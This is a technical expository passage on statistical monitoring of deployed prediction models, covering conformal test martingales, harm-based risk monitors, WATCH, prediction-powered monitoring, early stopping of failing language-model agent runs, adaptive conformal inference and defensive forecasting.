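The simplest monitor sounds an alarm whenever the true label's conformal p-value is 0.01 or less. For exchangeable data, it gives about 10 false alarms in 1,000 steps, and the chance of no false alarms in that time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the alarm sounds only when Sceptic's capital reaches 100, the probability of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%.

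The two kinds of monitoring differ in whether they assess each step alone or accumulate evidence over many steps, not in whether they use p-values or bets. An all-or-nothing bet, for example, could pay 100 if the p-value is at most 0.01 and nothing otherwise. An alarm at every payoff of 100 occurs at exactly the same steps as the p-value alarm, so it also gives about 10 false alarms in 1,000 steps. Conformal test martingales accumulate evidence, and they consist entirely of bets on p-values.

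With single-step alarms, stricter thresholds can again keep the probability of ever having a false alarm to at most 1%. For example, thresholds of 0.01 × 6/(π²n²) at step n add up to 0.01. But at step 1,000 the threshold is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. A smoothed conformal p-value at that step is at least θ/1,000, so even an observation stranger than all the others has only about a 6 in a million chance of triggering the alarm.

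Single-step p-values are better suited to finding individual strange cases. A bank that screens 1,000 transactions a day wants a list of suspicious ones rather than a test of the whole stream. If 10 are fraudulent and all have very small p-values, a threshold of 0.01 also flags about 10 legitimate ones, so about half of the flagged transactions are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the cases with the k smallest p-values. It is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases below α. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried it with 1,000 reference observations and α = 20% on a standard data set for anomaly detection. The procedure found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of the flagged cases were false alarms. Versions for streams are more conservative because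 they must classify each case before later p-values are available.

### Betting on coverage errors

Sceptic can also bet directly on the misses. Suppose the operator issues 90% sets from smoothed p-values in the online protocol, so that a set misses its label exactly when the p-value is 0.1 or less. Sceptic multiplies the capital by 3 after each miss and by 7/9 after each hit. These multipliers define a betting function of the p-value with integral 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the capital is a conformal test martingale.

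If misses rise to 30%, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154

per step, and the capital reaches 100 after about 30 steps. Nine misses and 21 hits, for example, multiply it by almost exactly 100.

Betting is often criticized for detecting changes slowly, and a test at a fixed time can be faster. Suppose the operator counts the misses in 23 predictions and sounds an alarm if there are seven or more. The alarm sounds with probability 0.6% if the miss rate is 10%, and slightly more than half the time if it is 30%. But if the operator repeats the count for every new batch of 23, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is about 22%. Testing in batches suits an operator who can accept a false alarm about every 4,000 steps, while betting suits one who wants to limit the probability of ever having one.

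The result also depends on the chosen bet. The bet above gains in the long run only if the miss rate exceeds about 18.6%, so it would never reliably detect a rise to 15%. The best bet for that rise multiplies the capital by 1.5 after a miss and by about 0.944 after a hit, and typically needs about 376 steps to reach 100. If Sceptic puts half the starting capital into each bet, the total typically reaches 100 after about 35 steps for a rise to 30% and at most about 433 for a rise to 15%. Not knowing the size of the change therefore delays detection only slightly here. A rise to 15% takes long to detect mainly because 15% is so close to 10%. Capital lost before a late change can delay detection much more, so a monitor that runs for long needs CUSUM or one of the restarting mixtures described earlier.

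### Testing for harm instead of change

A conformal martingale can raise an alarm when the data change in a way that does no harm, or even when the predictions improve. If the operator cares only about harm, Sceptic can test a hypothesis about losses. A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a prediction turned out to be, for example 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The hypothesis is that the expected loss at each step, given the past, is at most a limit r. Sceptic multiplies the capital by

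1 + λ(loss − r),

choosing λ between 0 and 1/r before each step. The upper limit on λ prevents debt, because the factor is lowest when the loss is 0, where it equals 1 − λr. Under the hypothesis, the expected factor is at most 1, so the capital is a test supermartingale and Ville's inequality applies.

Timans, Verma and colleagues build their monitor on this bet in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). The proof does not need exchangeability, so the data may drift, depend on one another or react to the predictions, as long as the losses stay between 0 and 1.

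With r = 0.1 and λ = 20/9, the factor is 3 after a miss and 7/9 after a hit, which is the same bet on coverage errors as before. A capital of 100 is therefore evidence against exchangeability and against every process in which the probability of a miss, given the past, never exceeds 10%. Most other conformal bets don't provide this second kind of evidence.

Timans and colleagues run a separate bet for each possible setting of a system, such as each cut-off for flagging an outlier. They keep each setting whose bet still has capital below 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. The operator may be able to switch to one of the remaining settings, but if there are none, the model itself probably needs an update. The guarantee covers each setting over time, but not an operator who keeps moving to whichever setting currently looks best.

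Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argued earlier for testing for harm, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Their monitor compares a model's expected loss after deployment with its expected loss on data like those used to develop it. It computes an upper confidence bound for the original loss from a held-back sample and a lower confidence bound for the loss since deployment. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every label. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities.

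One of their simulations has two overlapping classes, with 25% of the original data in class 1. The best classifier for these data mislabels about 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0, for an overall error rate of 12.7%. The error rate falls if class 1 becomes rarer. It rises if class 1 becomes more common, but by more than 5 percentage points only when class 1 makes up more than about 44% of the data. A test of exchangeability could raise an alarm for any of these shifts.

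They also tested the monitor on images. In the first test, a small neural network classified handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion, and they counted a rise of 10 percentage points in its error rate as harmful. Only a slight displacement of the digit was consistently harmful, though it looks the least serious to a human eye. The second test used prediction sets for small colour photographs, with a target coverage of 90% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently harmed coverage.

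The two kinds of monitor define harm differently. Timans and colleagues' hypothesis fails if the expected loss exceeds the limit at even one step. When the data may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average expected loss since deployment, so a long period of low loss can hide a recent increase. Suppose the limit is 15%, and the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then 30%. The average passes the limit only after another 333 steps, so a test of that average should not raise an alarm before then. For a sudden change, Shekhar and Ramdas prove in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) that their method's expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

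### WATCH

The alternative is to keep conformal p-values and adjust them for changes that the predictor can handle. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger but the relation between age and risk stays the same, the predictions remain good and no alarm is needed. But if a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the operator should know quickly.

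WATCH weights each reference observation by how common similar objects are in the new data. Suppose the reference set has 50 younger and 50 older patients, and 80% of new patients are younger. Each younger reference patient then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each older one gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If 10 older and two younger reference patients have higher scores than a new younger patient, weighting lowers the unsmoothed p-value from 13/101, or 0.129, to 8.8/101.6, or 0.087. The new score looks stranger after weighting because the comparison is mainly with younger patients, who tend to have lower scores.

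WATCH runs two martingales. The first bets on scores that depend only on the objects. When its capital passes a threshold, WATCH starts to estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old objects from new ones. The second martingale bets on the p-values of the labelled observations, using the weights once they are available. If only the first martingale grows, WATCH has adapted to the change. If only the second grows, the relation between objects and labels has probably changed. If both grow, the new objects are probably too different from the old ones for weighting to help.

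Prinster and colleagues tested this on data from a medical spending survey, with a harmless change in the patients after 500 of 3,000 observations. The ordinary 90% sets covered more labels than before, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and the weighted sets became narrower while keeping their coverage. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate increases in brightness but did for the most severe one.

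They also compared delays after harmful changes in the relation between objects and labels. The table gives the average number of steps to an alarm over 200 runs. The loss-based methods come from Podkopaev and Ramdas and monitor only whether each prediction set misses its label. The first two methods limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the last two aim for an average of 20,000 steps between false alarms.

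| Data | Weighted martingale | Loss-based test | Shiryaev–Roberts with weighted bets | Loss-based change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The weighted martingale is three to five times as fast as the loss-based test, but the two change detectors differ much less in speed, and for bicycle hire they are equally fast. The loss-based methods have less information, since they use only hits and misses and need extra data set aside to estimate the original loss. They also test for something narrower, since their alarm is evidence that the miss rate has risen. An alarm from WATCH can also mean that the estimated weights are wrong.

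WATCH's guarantee against false alarms holds only if the weights are exactly right. The first four versions of the paper also omitted a condition from the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues now show, with an example of three observations, that weighted p-values can each be uniform and still depend on one another. The corrected theorem requires that, given the values of the past observations, their order does not affect the next one. This condition holds for the changes that WATCH adapts to. But once WATCH starts to adapt, it freezes the reference set to save computation, so the later p-values share one sample and are not exactly independent.

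### Late and missing labels

A bet on misses or losses can be settled only when the label arrives. If labels arrive three weeks late, the alarm is delayed by three weeks too. Detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 30% takes 30 labelled observations, which means 600 predictions if the operator labels a random one in twenty. Coverage methods have the same problem, because checking whether a set missed the label requires knowing the label.

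One response is to monitor the inputs, for example by tracking the classifier's confidence in its answers, which Liu and colleagues recommend as an early warning. This again triggers alarms for harmless changes, and it can miss a change in how inputs relate to labels.

A second model can also supply provisional labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor this way in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step they have one observation with a true label and 15 without. They estimate the loss from the provisional labels, then correct that estimate by the difference between true and provisional losses on the labelled observations. If the provisional labels imply an error rate of 12%, but the true rate on labelled cases is 5 percentage points higher than the provisional one, the corrected estimate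 is 17%. A poor second model makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it.

In the main test, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several standard benchmarks. From step 200, the test added questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The average expected loss passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor that used only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the one with provisional labels at about step 500. The gain from provisional labels depended on the model that supplied them. With a method that adjusts the weight of these labels, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. These delays are long even though the experiments usually allowed a false alarm with probability up to 25%.

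For photographs with increasing noise, the loss exceeded the permitted level at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with provisional labels and about step 800 without them. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that such monitors also need assumptions about the accuracy of the model that fills in the labels, and that these assumptions are hard to check without true labels.

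Conformal sets can take the place of provisional labels. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest loss that any label in the set would give. This smallest loss is at most the true loss if the set contains the true label, and exceeds it by at most 1 otherwise. The average smallest loss is therefore at most the expected loss plus the sets' miss rate. With 95% sets and a loss limit of 0.1, an average smallest loss above 0.15 shows that the limit has been passed. The argument requires the sets to keep 95% coverage after the change, which a monitor without labels cannot verify. Csillag and colleagues propose conformal methods that keep their coverage under particular kinds of change.

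### Stopping an agent that is failing

An operator can also use betting to monitor a single task that takes many steps. A language-model agent may search for documents, run code and reason about the results before it gives an answer. A second model, the verifier, often scores each step, but the operator cannot determine from a low score alone how likely the agent is to fail. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns these scores into a test of the hypothesis that the final answer will be correct.

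The capital after t steps is the probability of the scores so far in failing runs, divided by their probability in successful runs. If both probabilities are known, the capital is a test martingale, and in failing runs its logarithm grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process. Sadhuka and colleagues instead estimate the ratio from a few hundred earlier runs. Suppose 80% of runs succeed and the scores so far imply a 60% chance of failure. The odds of failure are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and multiplying them by the original odds of success, 0.8/0.2 = 4, gives a capital of 6.

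Errors in the estimated ratio can make the capital grow in successful runs, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold using the highest capital reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the method needs at least 116 such runs, and with exactly 116 the threshold is the highest capital in any of them. The false-alarm guarantee comes from the ranks of these highest values, as in conformal prediction, and the bet determines how quickly evidence accumulates.

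The tests of the method used six collections of questions, two agents that call external tools, and one model that reasons step by step. The table shows the results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

| Rule for stopping a run | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| verifier's score, read as a probability | 60% | 84% |
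| estimated capital, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| verifier's score, threshold from earlier runs | 12% | 36% |
| estimated capital, threshold from earlier runs | 31% | 78% |

The second rule uses a randomised version of Ville's threshold that makes it easier to stop a run at its last step. The rule exceeded the limit only slightly here. The last two rules choose their thresholds in the same way, so the difference between them shows the value of accumulating evidence.

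Stopping early also saves computation. On a collection of mathematics problems, the method used 84% of the original number of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The three methods based only on verifier scores needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy.

The guarantee applies to each run separately. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an operator with 1,000 successful runs a day can expect the monitor to stop up to 50 of them by mistake. The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the earlier ones, so the operator needs a second monitor to detect changes in the agent or its tasks.

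### Keeping coverage on any data

Coverage methods can do something that a monitor cannot, which is to correct the error rate without waiting for an alarm. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). In a simple version, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most a threshold q. After each step, the threshold changes by

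η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and η is a fixed step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005.

If all scores lie between 0 and B and the threshold starts in this range, the number of misses in T steps differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η on every data sequence. A threshold above B includes every label, so the next step is a hit and the threshold falls. A threshold below 0 excludes every label, so the next step is a miss and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore never moves far outside the range. Its total change is η times the difference between the number of misses and αT, so this difference is bounded.

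For B = 1 and η = 0.05, the bound keeps the number of misses within 21 of its target. Over 1,000 steps, the miss rate is then between 7.9% and 12.1%, even if an adversary chooses the data. Over 100 steps, the bound allows any rate up to 31%.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that the guarantee survives other changes to the sets because the update depends only on the sequence of hits and misses. This makes the method robust, but it also means that a correct error rate is little evidence of a good predictor. A rule that ignores the data, giving every possible label 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, has an error rate of 10%. If a model slowly becomes useless, the adaptive sets grow until they contain nearly every label, while the error rate stays near its target.

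The bound also allows misses to cluster. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 when a sudden failure raises every score to 1. The sets miss 18 labels in a row before the threshold passes 1. If Sceptic starts betting on misses at the moment of the failure and triples the capital with each one, the alarm sounds after five misses.

Sceptic should bet on the errors of sets that do not adapt. The adaptive sets above never miss more than 0.1T + 21 times by step T, so a Sceptic who uses the factors 3 and 7/9 from the start cannot have a capital of 100 after step 204, whatever happens to the data. By restarting the bet, Sceptic could still detect a cluster of misses, but not a slow decline to which the threshold keeps adjusting. Han and colleagues saw the same effect in their forecasting system, where some changes were visible in the uncorrected errors but not in the corrected ones.

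Coverage over short periods is harder to guarantee. The original method had a bound for it only if the size of the changes was known, the data came from a particular kind of random process, and the model was never refitted. Gibbs and Candès removed these conditions in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) with a method that also adapts to the speed of the changes. They still assume that coverage varies smoothly with the chosen error level to turn the method's bound into one on coverage.

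The long-run guarantee makes the prediction sets unstable even when the data distribution doesn't change. For IID data, chance alone makes the number of misses in a million steps vary by about 300 around 100,000. Keeping that number within 21 of 100,000 forces the method to counteract this variation, so the sets keep growing and shrinking. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine how much of this instability is unavoidable. They require the observed miss rate after T steps to be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every data sequence. They measure the instability by summing, over all steps, how far the probability of coverage given the past is from its target when the data are IID.

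For ordinary split conformal prediction, this total grows like √T. Gui and colleagues prove that a method that meets the requirement can match this rate if β is at most 1/2. For larger β, the total must grow at least like T^β. Their method uses the ordinary conformal set and overrides it only when the next error could break the requirement. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps is less efficient, since its total grows like T^((1+β)/2). Ignoring constants, for β = 1/2 and a million steps, the totals are 1,000 for the new method and about 32,000 for the adaptive one. An operator can therefore have a long-run guarantee on any data and nearly the usual behaviour on IID data, but must accept a looser guarantee than a fixed step size provides.

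### Defensive forecasting

Guarantees that hold on any data sequence also follow from Shafer and Vovk's betting game. In 2005, Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer proposed a strategy for Forecaster called defensive forecasting. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys the methods that grew out of it, which make predictions by correcting past mistakes instead of trying to foresee the future.

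Suppose Sceptic must announce before each round how many tickets s(p) to buy at each possible price p, and that s(p) changes continuously with p. Forecaster can then choose a price at which Sceptic cannot gain. If Sceptic would buy tickets at every price, Forecaster sets the price at 1, and a ticket can pay no more than it costs. If Sceptic would sell at every price, Forecaster sets it at 0. Otherwise Sceptic buys at some prices and sells at others, so by continuity Sceptic does nothing at some price in between, and Forecaster chooses that price.

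Forecaster can use this against a Sceptic who would become rich if the forecasts were bad. Let D be the sum of all past differences y − p between outcomes and forecasts, and let Sceptic buy D tickets at any price. Forecaster then predicts 1 when D is positive and 0 when it is negative. In each round D² changes by 2D(y − p) + (y − p)². The first term is twice Sceptic's gain, which is never positive, and the second is at most 1. After T rounds, D² is therefore at most T, so D is between −√T and √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the average forecast differs from the observed frequency by at most 0.01, whatever outcomes Reality chooses.

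These forecasts are useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because they are nearly always 0 or 1 and ignore the weather. Forecaster can make better ones by defending against a Sceptic who also looks for errors at particular forecast values or for particular kinds of object. For example, it should then rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast near 30%. This agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies is called calibration, and Perdomo and Recht show how to achieve many forms of it.

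Adaptive conformal inference has a similar structure. The total change in its threshold equals the winnings of a Sceptic who buys η tickets on a miss at price α in every round. When this Sceptic wins, the next set becomes larger, which makes another miss less likely. Timans and colleagues note that rolling risk control, which extends the adaptive method to other losses, adds up the same differences between loss and limit that their test bets on, but uses the sum to resize the sets instead of to sound an alarm.

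A Forecaster who defends successfully against one Sceptic prevents that Sceptic from becoming rich, even if the underlying model has stopped working. An operator who wants both protection and warning can give users the corrected sets and let Sceptic bet against the uncorrected ones. The width of the corrected sets also shows the operator how much uncertainty the correction has passed on to the user.
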